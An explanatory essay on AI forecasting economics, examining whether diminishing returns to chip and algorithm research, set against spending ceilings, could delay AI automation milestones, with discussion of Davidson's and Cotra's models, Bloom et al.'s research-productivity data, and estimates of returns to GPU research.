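# Diminishing returns to hardware and software research and whether they could delay AI milestones

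## The argument that AI milestones could be delayed

AI systems improve when developers train them with more computation or with algorithms that use computation more efficiently. Research contributes to both by producing better training methods and chips that perform more computation per dollar. In most fields, research has diminishing returns, meaning that the easy improvements come first and each later one takes more work. The chip industry kept up its pace of improvement for decades by putting more people and money into research. It cannot do so indefinitely, because research and the computers that run AI can take up only a limited share of economic output. Progress could therefore slow before AI transforms the economy or greatly speeds up its own development.

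### Effective compute

Forecasters often track AI progress by effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. They count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, split the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

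effective compute = spending on computation × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Spending is the money that goes into the training run. Price-performance is the computation that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency, which Davidson calls software, is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the FLOP, algorithmic efficiency has doubled, which helps the developer as much as buying twice as many chips.

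Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in which spending doubles every 2 years after 2025, price-performance every 2.5 years, and algorithmic efficiency every 2 to 3 years. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, effective compute doubles 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3 times a year, and a ten-thousandfold increase takes about ten years. If spending hits a ceiling and afterwards grows only as fast as an economy expanding by 3% a year, it contributes about 0.04 doublings a year instead of 0.5, and the same ten-thousandfold increase takes nearly sixteen years.

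Even that is too optimistic, because it assumes chips and algorithms keep improving at their old rates. Money also pays for the research behind those improvements, so a ceiling on research budgets would eventually slow both.

Effective compute is a simplification. Davidson left training data out of his framework and treated every new idea as a way to save computation, so a radically different kind of AI would not fit the framework.

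### Two kinds of milestone

An economic milestone is a threshold of AI's effect on work or output. Davidson used two, AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, which includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the turning of the wrench. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable and that firms could rearrange their work for it within a year. To automate a task, AI must be able to perform it, and there must be enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task now. Davidson admitted that 20% was a fairly arbitrary starting point, but it is still a large amount. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to labour, so 20% of labour's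 share is about $10 trillion.

Other economic milestones are rates of growth. World output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, in under four at 20%, and in under three at 30%. Growth milestones depend on firms using AI, so they can be delayed for reasons unrelated to research. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that AI might go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them in about three years, but that deploying it across the economy would take about ten. He attributed the slower deployment to the usual lags in adopting new technology, resistance from workers and organisations, and caution.

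A research-acceleration milestone is a threshold of AI's effect on AI research, such as doubling its pace or fully automating it. The Cold Takes blog post *Forecasting Transformative AI* sets a broader target, AI that can do essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological advance.

If AI automates a fraction x of research tasks and does each at least as well as people did, researchers can move to the remaining tasks, and the pace of research rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). Automating half the tasks therefore at least doubles the pace. Davidson warned that this boost is short-term, because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

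He expected AI research to be automated before most other work. There is plenty of code to train on, the job involves little handling of physical objects, and AI researchers know their own tasks best. If he was right, the research-acceleration milestones will come first and make the economic ones arrive sooner.

### The five premises

The case for delay has five premises.

1. Each further doubling of chip quality or algorithmic efficiency takes more research than the last.
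2. Steady progress therefore needs an ever-growing research input, whether labour, money or computation.
3. The share of economic output that goes to this research and to AI computation cannot rise forever.
4. The milestones lie further off than progress can reach before that share levels off.
5. AI's own contribution to research does not make up the shortfall.

Premises 1 to 3 imply only that progress will slow at some point. They are consistent with AI automating all cognitive work in the 2030s and chip progress stalling in the 2050s. Premise 4 puts the slowdown before the milestones. Premise 5 rules out the obvious way to avoid a delay, which is to have AI do the research that the economy can no longer afford to pay people to do.

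The conclusion is a delay because research budgets keep growing with the economy even after their share of it levels off, so chips and algorithms keep improving. The pace of improvement depends on how fast budgets grow and on r, the number of times a technology doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

Premises 3 and 5 also interact. If spending is capped at a share of output, the cap in dollars rises faster when AI speeds up economic growth. In Davidson's model, if growth in world output rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster.

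### From growth economics to AI forecasts

Growth economists worked out the first three premises long before anyone applied them to AI. For Our Posterity's reading list, *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, credits the insight that ideas get harder to find to two papers that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones traced this family of models back to Kenneth Arrow's work of 1962. In these models, called semi-endogenous, growth comes from research inside the economy, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the research effort expands. Jones (2021) explained in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that the United States has grown faster than its long-run rate for more than fifty years because education rose, the economy made better use of its talent, and research took up more of the world's effort. Growth could slow markedly once such increases run out, which is premise 3 applied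 to a whole economy.

The standard evidence for premises 1 and 2 comes from computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace has held because the number of researchers working to sustain it has grown. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

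Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, applied limits of this kind to transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, using the human brain and its evolution as guides, and when a developer could afford that much. To estimate when, she projected the same three factors, each along a curve that climbs exponentially and then flattens, as *Transformative AI and Compute* describes. She assumed that price-performance would level off after a millionfold gain, and that spending on a training run would level off at 1% of the output of the largest national economy, a limit she set by comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

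Cotra was aware of premise 1. She attributed the recent slowdown in the fall of chip prices partly to "diminishing returns in the silicon chip manufacturing industry". But her curves were functions of time and did not include research effort. They also left out AI's help with research, so in effect she assumed premise 5.

Hadshar's later *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* ran Cotra's model with the expectations of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years and the price of computation to halve only every 4.1 years. With these inputs, the median date moved to about 2090. The size of the shift shows how much the date depends on these two trends, which is a good reason to take premise 4 seriously. The result is weak evidence for 2090 itself, because by 2023 the largest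 training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024.

Davidson's 2023 report made two large changes to Cotra's method. It replaced the fixed curves with semi-endogenous equations, in which chips and algorithms improve in response to research spending, with returns fitted to historical data. It also let AI take over research tasks gradually, long before it can do everything. Although the new model included diminishing returns, rising investment and automated research outweighed them, and its median date for full automation was about ten years earlier than the one from Cotra's method.

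The argument for delay appears in a footnote to the same Open Philanthropy report. In the main text, Davidson wrote that the world would probably avoid full automation by 2060 only if the training requirements are very large and AI does not become useful much before it can do everything. Otherwise, useful AI would come early and speed up the remaining progress. He called this "a bit oversimplified" in the footnote, because poor returns to hardware and software research could keep the world from reaching even the lower thresholds in time. Progress will also slow once the share of output that goes to research stops rising, "as it must do eventually". And AI might have large effects on the economy while being of little use for AI research.

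### Where the disagreement lies

Both sides accept premises 1 to 3. Davidson, who thought fast progress likely, built all three into his model, which caps spending on hardware research at 1% of world output. Premise 3 is almost a matter of arithmetic, since research spending can't exceed total output. People disagree only about the numbers, such as how steeply returns fall and how high the ceiling is, and these numbers affect premise 4.

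Premise 4 depends on how far away the milestones are and how much more spending can rise. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to 100% automation would take 10,000 times more effective compute, though he thought any factor from 10 up to 100 million plausible. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives reasons why the distance could be short or long. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times larger needs only about ten times the training computation, so the distance may be short. But AI is much better at some tasks than at others, so it might automate the fifth of all work that suits it best and still be far from automating the rest. Similarly, people have automated perhaps 80% of the cognitive tasks of the year 1700 with tools that brought them nowhere near automating all of them. The chimpanzee comparison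 is the weaker argument because it puts intelligence on a single scale, which assumes that AI's abilities are not uneven.

Davidson estimated in 2023 that the world spent about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research. The first economic milestone would be worth $10 trillion a year, so spending on both could grow a great deal before reaching a limit.

The facts relevant to premise 5 have changed the most since then. As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a formal threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy.

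So AI does contribute, and the dispute is about how much. A possible reply to premise 5 is that AI could contribute enough to outweigh even a hundredfold fall in research productivity, as in a calculation that the blog Astral Codex Ten quoted in its account of Davidson's model. Suppose that 20,000 good researchers double algorithmic efficiency every two years, which makes 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. Suppose also that diminishing returns make a doubling a hundred times harder by the time AI can do all cognitive work, so that it takes 4 million researcher-years. The computers that trained such an AI could then run about 100 million copies of it on a tenth of their capacity. If each copy did the work of one researcher, the doubling would take a month or less.

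The weak point is the assumption that 100 million copies do as much useful work as 100 million researchers. Adding researchers leads to duplicated effort, and some steps have to wait for others. New algorithms need testing on computers, which the copies can't produce by thinking alone. A large training run can take months, and better chips need factories. Davidson allowed for all of these limits and still expected AI to speed up research considerably. A defender of premise 5 has to hold that they slow research more than he supposed.

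## How returns to research are defined and measured

How much 100 million AI researchers could achieve depends partly on how fast research gets harder as a technology improves. Economists describe this with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of improvement from the research going in and the level already reached:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of the technology, such as algorithmic efficiency or the price-performance of chips, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is research input per year, measured in researchers, money or computation. The exponent β sets how much harder improvement becomes as A rises, and λ sets how much extra progress comes from doing more research at the same time.

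*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this equation to AI algorithms, with A as algorithmic efficiency. It suggests tracking A by the time it takes to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose by the same factor.

When research input stays constant, β determines how A grows. If β is 0, A grows by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, A grows by the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage shrinks. If β is between 0 and 1, the yearly increase gets larger but the percentage still shrinks, and if β is above 1, the yearly increase itself gets smaller. Jones sometimes writes the exponent on A as φ (phi), which equals 1 − β. A positive φ means that past discoveries make new ones easier, and a negative φ means that they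 make new ones harder.

### From the equation to r

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

Whenever β is above 0, the denominator grows as the technology improves, and a constant research input produces slower and slower growth. To keep growth steady, the numerator has to rise at the same rate as the denominator. If E grows at a rate g_E, then E^λ grows at λ × g_E. If A grows at a rate g_A, then A^β grows at β × g_A. Setting the two equal gives

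g_A = (λ/β) × g_E = r × g_E

so r = λ/β. Take a technology with λ = 1 and β = 0.8, which makes r = 1.25. If research input grows by 20% a year, the technology can keep improving by 25% a year and doubles about every 2.8 years. If research hits a spending ceiling and afterwards grows by 3% a year, improvement eventually settles at 3.75% a year, and a doubling takes more than 18 years.

Davidson defined r using cumulative rather than yearly input. Under steady growth, both definitions give the same value because cumulative and yearly input grow at the same rate. They can give different values when growth is not steady and λ is below 1. A team that doubles its cumulative input by working longer at the same size gets 1/β doublings, which is more than λ/β, because it avoids the loss in productivity from adding more people in the same year.

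To double the technology once, cumulative input has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each successive doubling takes 2^(1/r) times the effort of the last. For r = 5.2 the factor is 1.14, and for r = 1.25 it is 1.74. If the first doubling takes 1,000 researcher-years, the tenth takes about 3,300 when r is 5.2 and about 147,000 when r is 1.25. Returns diminish in both cases, but with r = 5.2 a modest rise in research keeps progress going for a long time. It is therefore not enough to know that ideas are getting harder to find. (The value r = 1 matters for a separate reason: in simple models, AI that does all the research on its own software speeds progress up only if r is above 1.)

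The value of r also depends on the scale used to measure progress. The number of transistors on a chip is the square of the number along one side, so the same research gives an r twice as high for the total as for the number along a side. Comparisons of r between fields are therefore rough. For AI forecasts, the natural scale is effective compute.

### Why surges in research take time to matter

Suppose yearly research input has grown by 10% a year for decades. Cumulative input is then about ten times the current year's input. If funders suddenly double the yearly budget and it then grows at the old rate, cumulative input a year later is only about 10% higher than it would otherwise have been. With λ = 1 and r = 1.25, the technology is about 12% better as a result.

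A spending ceiling also slows progress only gradually. If the budget stops growing, cumulative input still rises by about 10% in the first year and by 5% a year ten years later, so the pace of improvement halves over a decade.

The parameter λ represents the parallelisation penalty. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress in a year. With λ = 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate one another's work or because the extra recruits are less able. Only the ratio λ/β can be estimated from a period of steady growth, so a technology with λ = 1 and β = 1 would look the same as one with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, although the two would respond very differently to a sudden surge in the number of researchers.

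In the calculation that Astral Codex Ten quoted, 100 million AI researchers replace 20,000 human ones after research has become a hundred times harder. With λ = 1, the AI researchers double algorithmic efficiency in about two weeks. With λ = 0.5, the 5,000-fold increase in researchers speeds up the work only about 71-fold, which is less than the hundredfold increase in difficulty, so the same doubling takes nearly three years.

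Nobody has a firm estimate of λ. Bloom and colleagues set it to 1. They argue that their measure of research already accounts for new recruits being less talented, and that duplication should be milder when research expands gradually than when it doubles within a year. They also note that the economist Michael Kremer considered values above 1, since researchers can learn from one another. Their reasoning fits the history of a slowly growing profession, but it gives little support for using λ = 1 when the research workforce multiplies within months.

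### Three things called diminishing returns

Diminishing returns to research, which β and r measure, mean that it takes increasing effort to make chips cheaper or algorithms more efficient. People often confuse them with two other patterns.

Diminishing returns to research are distinct from the shrinking gain from training larger models. Each tenfold increase in training computation tends to reduce a model's prediction error by less than the previous one did. This can happen while research on algorithms is going as well as ever, and it does not affect β. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two by treating AI capability as its own quantity, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training computation. In their model, growth in algorithmic efficiency can speed up while growth in capability does not, for instance if capability has a hard ceiling.

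The other is the shrinking economic value of extra capability. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* gives an extreme case. In his growth model, if physical capital and technology stay fixed, even infinite cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold, because building a house takes materials and machines as well as thought. Better AI would then add little to output for a while, even if the research that produced it went smoothly. A disappointing model release or a modest effect on growth is therefore weak evidence about returns to research.

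### How Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity

Bloom and colleagues defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of effective researchers. They calculated the number of effective researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the average income of men with a college degree. This gives the number of college-educated men that the whole budget, including the part spent on equipment, could have hired. Because wages rise as the economy grows, using spending without dividing by wages would make research productivity seem to fall even if a constant number of researchers kept growth steady. Dividing by wages also gives less weight to less able researchers, provided they earn less.

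If β, the rate at which research productivity falls as technology improves, were 0, as standard growth models assume, research productivity would be constant. For the United States as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research output by growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth not explained by increases in labour and capital. It measures research input by investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books and films.

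From the 1930s to the early 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold. Most of that fall reflects the increase in research effort, while slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two. Research productivity halved every 13 years on average, so the country had to double its research effort every 13 years to maintain the same growth rate. In the 1990s, productivity growth recovered enough for research productivity to rise slightly.

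The table gives their estimates for several fields. The last column is 1/β, which equals r if λ is 1. The ranges for crops come from two counts of research, a narrow one that covers only work on seeds and a broad one that adds crop protection.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
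| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.4 on the narrow count only |
| Sales of listed US firms | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the highest returns to research. This is because chip companies expanded research very quickly and made rapid progress as a result. A steep fall in research productivity can therefore reflect heavy investment in a field with high returns. For the economy as a whole, an r of 0.3 means that each doubling of productivity takes roughly ten times as much research as the one before.

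"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures medical progress in absolute gains, because life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years per decade. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Research productivity had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so a field can get easier before it gets harder. The number of new drugs approved per effective researcher fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014.

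The company data are cruder, since sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas. But they make it less likely that the case studies are unusual, because only 12% of 469 firms that Bloom and colleagues followed over three decades had rising research productivity.

Other researchers have found similar results abroad. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a newsletter review of the evidence, reports that Boeing and Hünermund repeated the company analysis for Germany and China and found declines in both, steeper in China. Miyagawa and Ishikawa found falling research productivity in manufacturing in Japan, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Their results for information services were mixed, with research productivity rising in Germany. Research productivity has a strong tendency to fall, but there are exceptions, some lasting decades.

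### Whether exponential growth is the right yardstick

The most basic objection is that these results follow from the choice of unit. Bloom and colleagues define one idea as whatever improves a technology by a fixed percentage. They admit that this definition is convenient and that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series asks why exponential growth should be the benchmark.

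Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show how much measured research productivity depends on what counts as one idea. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in chips fell 18-fold if each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. They also object that Bloom et al. measure progress differently across fields. Crop yields and life expectancy have both grown linearly, but Bloom et al. measure gains in crop yields in percentages and gains in life expectancy in years. If each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, medical research productivity rose by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006.

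The arithmetic is right, but the two results for chips don't conflict. A β of 0.2 means a φ of 0.8, so each researcher adds more and more transistors while the percentage gain per researcher shrinks. For crops and the economy as a whole, the objection is weaker than it seems. Guzey and colleagues say that American productivity has also grown linearly since 1950. If so, productivity rose by about the same amount each year while research effort multiplied, so each researcher added less even in absolute terms. Bloom and colleagues make a similar point in their reply, printed as an appendix to the essay. They argue that if it takes exponentially growing research to get linear growth, exponential growth is certainly getting harder.

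What's New Under the Sun adds that many growth models with constant research productivity assume that a fixed bundle of research resources produces a fixed absolute gain, rather than simply that a scientist produces a fixed percentage gain. Those resources improve with the economy, as computers get faster and knowledge accumulates. The models therefore predict that a constant number of scientists could sustain exponential growth, which the data contradict.

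Nintil's author, who rechecked the chip figures on the blog, could not explain why research difficulty should grow faster than the tools improve. Particle physicists need far bigger machines than Marie Curie did, but they also have far better tools for building them. *Where I have landed on ideas getting harder to find* argues that growth depends on the balance between harder ideas and better ways of finding them. Growth has accelerated over the long run, so the improvements must usually have outpaced the rising difficulty. But the paper counts a larger total research input, with more people doing research, among those improvements, so its argument is consistent with a β well above 0.

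The choice of measure is less of a problem for AI milestones, because forecasters state the distance to them as a multiple. Davidson's ten-thousandfold gap between 20% and 100% automation is about 13 doublings however one counts ideas, so the important question is how much research each doubling takes.

### Errors in counting researchers

Wages may be a poor guide to talent. Guzey and colleagues argue that the best researchers earn too little relative to what they contribute, so if they leave a field, the wage correction misses much of the loss. They then test how far such errors could go in the chip study:

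- Counting only semiconductor research cuts the 18-fold rise in effort to 8-fold, an adjustment that Bloom and colleagues made themselves as a check.
- If half of today's semiconductor research serves purposes other than packing more transistors onto a chip, the rise is 4-fold.
- If the typical researcher has slipped from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75%, and produces a quarter as many ideas as a result, the rise disappears.
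- If older, more bureaucratic companies make research twice as hard to carry through, chip ideas have become easier to find.

Guzey and colleagues find it implausible that the research needed for a doubling stayed constant. They are right to doubt this result, because it depends mostly on the adjustment for talent, which extrapolates from how often mathematically gifted teenagers later obtained patents and doctorates. Nintil used a different set of companies, chip manufacturers and their equipment suppliers, and found that research effort rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015, whether adjusted for wages or for general inflation.

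The smaller corrections still matter because they change r. For chips, r is about 5 if research effort rose 18-fold, about 7 if it rose 8-fold, and about 11 if it rose 4-fold. So if Bloom and colleagues overestimated the growth in research effort, returns still diminish, but more slowly, and the case for delay is weaker.

### Research with other goals

Companies may also be spending on research that the chosen measure of progress leaves out. Crop scientists work on drought resistance and on cutting pesticide use, neither of which shows up as a higher yield in a normal year. What's New Under the Sun argues that this effect is real but probably too small to explain the measured decline in research productivity. Research on corn rose between 6-fold and 20-fold, depending on the count. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the share of that work aimed at yields would have had to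 fall by 83% to 95%. Bloom and colleagues raise the related possibility that established firms have turned to defensive research to protect their market position.

The objection is much stronger against the figure for the whole economy, because no one is trying to maximise total factor productivity. It also moves with recessions, regulation and how well firms use their workers. Guzey and colleagues note that it fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16%. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970. It barely counts free services such as Wikipedia. The economy-wide r of 0.3 is therefore a poor guide to the returns to research in any particular technology, including chips and algorithms.

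New data on patents suggest that part of the decline happens after the research is done. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracked patenting by all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, but the growth that firms achieved apart from their patents declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas have become harder to sell.

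Patents are an imperfect count of inventions, since companies can split one invention into several filings. But their steady link to productivity is evidence that they have not become trivial, and it challenges the usual reading of the economy-wide data. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Washington think tank EIG, argues that adding many AI researchers would do more for growth if the main constraint is that each researcher achieves less than if it is the difficulty of turning inventions into growth.

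That would delay the economic milestones more than the research-acceleration ones. An AI company that finds a more efficient training method can use it in its next model without first selling it to anyone. Researchers can also measure technical progress in chips and algorithms directly, without using economic growth or patents as a proxy.

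## Returns to research on computer hardware

Chips are a good test of premises 1 and 2, because companies have published their research budgets and the performance of their products for more than fifty years. Both premises hold up. Each improvement has required more research than the last, and progress has slowed when research grew more slowly. But the increase in research per improvement has been small, so the returns to chip research are among the highest economists have measured.

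### The Moore's law case

Bloom and colleagues based their chip figures on the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung also do research on other things, so for them the economists counted only a share of the budget, which they estimated from the company's patents. They treated progress as constant, with the number of transistors on a chip growing at 35% a year. (This is a continuously compounded rate. From one year to the next the number rises by 42%, which doubles it every two years.)

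The number of effective researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but progress did not speed up. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

The estimated rise in research depends on which companies' research is counted. For the 8-fold estimate, Bloom and colleagues scaled each company's research budget by the share of its patents that were for semiconductors. A broader count, which gives half weight to conglomerates and to newer makers of memory and other chips, puts the rise at 26-fold. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, mainly because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. A company that grows into a market leader takes over work that other companies used to do, so the growth in its research exaggerates how much harder the work became.

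Bloom and colleagues also considered ideas borrowed from other fields, such as materials science. These would make chip research look more productive than it is, so they can't explain the decline. Missing some of the early research is a more serious risk, because it would exaggerate the rise in effort. To reduce this risk, they included once-prominent companies such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

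### Rising effort with high returns

Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled nearly 22 times. This gives an r of about 5 doublings in transistor count per doubling of research effort. Each doubling in transistor count took only about 14% more researchers than the one before, which compounds to a factor of 18 over 22 doublings. Companies kept expanding research because a modest budget increase was enough to achieve the next doubling.

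Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* makes the same calculation for price-performance, which matters more for AI than the number of transistors. He took Bloom and colleagues' data on semiconductor research spending, extended it past 2015, adjusted it for inflation and calculated the cumulative total. He then divided the growth rate of price-performance by the growth rate of that total. The last row of the table covers graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built for video games that now do most AI computation.

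| Period | Yearly growth in cumulative research | Yearly growth in price-performance | Doubling time of price-performance | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 1.3 years | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 1.1 years | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 3.0 years | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs | 5.4% | 28% | 2.5 years | 5.2 |

Davidson used the GPU figure, 28% ÷ 5.4% = 5.2, as his central estimate.

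Growth in price-performance fell from 61% a year before 2008 to 23% afterwards, and lower returns account for less than half of the drop. Even if r had stayed at 7.1, 5.4% annual growth in cumulative research would have raised price-performance by only about 38% a year. So most of the slowdown came from companies expanding research more slowly, which is a small historical example of the delay that premise 2 implies.

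The apparent fall in r after 2008 is less certain. Davidson's estimate of 4.3 for 2008 to 2018 uses prices from only the first and last years of that period. If the price for either year were wrong by a factor of two, r would be about 3 or 5.5.

He expected progress to keep slowing in the 2020s, until companies and governments recognised AI's value and raised their research budgets. He guessed that spending on hardware research would then grow 17% a year. With an r of 5.2, price-performance would eventually grow 88% a year, doubling about every nine months. But he thought it would take more than ten years to reach that pace, because growth in cumulative research lags behind growth in yearly spending.

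### Which research budget counts

Davidson counted all semiconductor research, about $80 billion in 2022. He could have counted only the design of AI chips, which he estimated at perhaps a few billion dollars a year, or all research on computing and electronics, which came to about $400 billion.

Using a narrower research budget lowers r, because narrow budgets have grown faster than broad ones. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, raised its research spending by 14% a year between 2005 and 2021. If that is the relevant budget, r for GPUs is only about 2 (28% ÷ 14%). As with Intel, this estimate is probably too low, because Nvidia's chips also improved through research at other companies, including TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon.

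A forecaster can use either value of r, provided they multiply it by the growth rate of the same budget. Multiplying the industry-wide r of 5.2 by Nvidia's 14% would give growth of 73% a year, more than twice the actual rate. Davidson suggested that the narrow budget matters more over the next few years, when designers can still adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI. Over longer periods, progress may need new kinds of computer, which makes the broad budget more relevant. The broad budget also has less room to grow before it reaches a spending ceiling.

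Better chips require spending on factories that can make them as well as on research. In 2025, TSMC spent NT$246 billion on research and NT$1,272 billion, about five times as much, on buildings and equipment. None of the estimates of r include this capital spending.

### Gains that designers can make only once

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) tracked 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025. Performance per dollar rose by 41% a year for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers and by 31% a year for 32-bit numbers, which are more precise. The paper did not adjust prices for inflation, which averaged about 2.5% a year. After that adjustment, r is about 6.8 for 16-bit arithmetic and 5.5 for 32-bit, if cumulative research kept growing at 5.4% a year.

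Much of the 16-bit gain came from two changes by Nvidia. It added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, in 2017. Together these raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold, which adds about 13 percentage points to annual growth over 18 years. Without that gain, r would be about 4.4. Published trends also disagree partly because researchers treat tensor cores differently. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports 16-bit growth of 36% a year and counts tensor cores as an additional improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues include tensor cores in their trend and get 62%.

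Gains from lowering numerical precision are also clearly limited. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second, and AI models work well with imprecise arithmetic. Nvidia's latest chips can already use 4-bit numbers, which leaves at most two more halvings, to two bits and then to one. Nvidia has also made room for AI arithmetic by cutting back on the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need. Its 64-bit performance peaked in 2022, and by 2025 AMD's best chip was 63 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic.

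Removing every one-time gain from the estimates of r would be a mistake, however. The switch from general-purpose processors to GPUs could also happen only once, but designers have since found further gains from tensor cores, faster memory and joining several chips together. The estimates come from a period when such changes arrived every few years, so they are too high for the future only if designers find new ones less often.

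### Prices and profit margins

Price-performance depends on the price buyers pay, which includes the seller's profit. Nvidia (2026) reported a gross margin of 75.0% for the quarter that ended in January 2026, so each $100 of sales cost Nvidia about $25 to supply. If competition pushed the margin down to 50%, the same goods would sell for $50, and price-performance would double without any research. Such competition is possible, since AMD's best chip of 2025 slightly outperformed Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic. But Del Sozzo and colleagues don't think the gap has narrowed enough to threaten Nvidia's dominance.

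Google and Amazon avoid most of this markup by designing their own chips and paying other companies to make them. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the average AI chip bought at the end of 2025. The comparison favors Google because it uses Google's own costs rather than a market price.

Margins distort the level of price-performance more than its recent trend. Nvidia's margin was 73.0% a year earlier, so it has hardly changed. A return to ordinary margins would give buyers a one-time improvement in price-performance equal to a year or two of progress at the current rate.

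### Physical limits

Transistors can't shrink forever, because their thinnest parts are now a few dozen atoms across, and the thinner these parts get, the more current leaks through when the transistor is switched off. Chips can't grow much larger either, because lithography machines can print only a limited area at a time. Nvidia's designs had come close to that limit, so since 2024 the company has joined two pieces of silicon to make one processor. This roughly doubles performance but uses twice as much silicon, so it improves price-performance much less.

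Energy is a related constraint. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors could run at lower voltages, so a chip could hold more of them without getting hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended when further cuts in voltage caused too much leakage. Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) cites its end and the slowing of Moore's law as reasons for the shift to specialised chips. Without Dennard scaling, power use has risen, from 171 watts for Nvidia's top chip in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

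Performance has risen much faster than power use, so the energy needed for each operation has kept falling. In principle it could fall much further. The theoretical minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at room temperature is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, uses about 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for an 8-bit operation, about 80 million times as much. The practical room for improvement is far smaller, because one operation erases many bits and moving signals along wires also takes energy.

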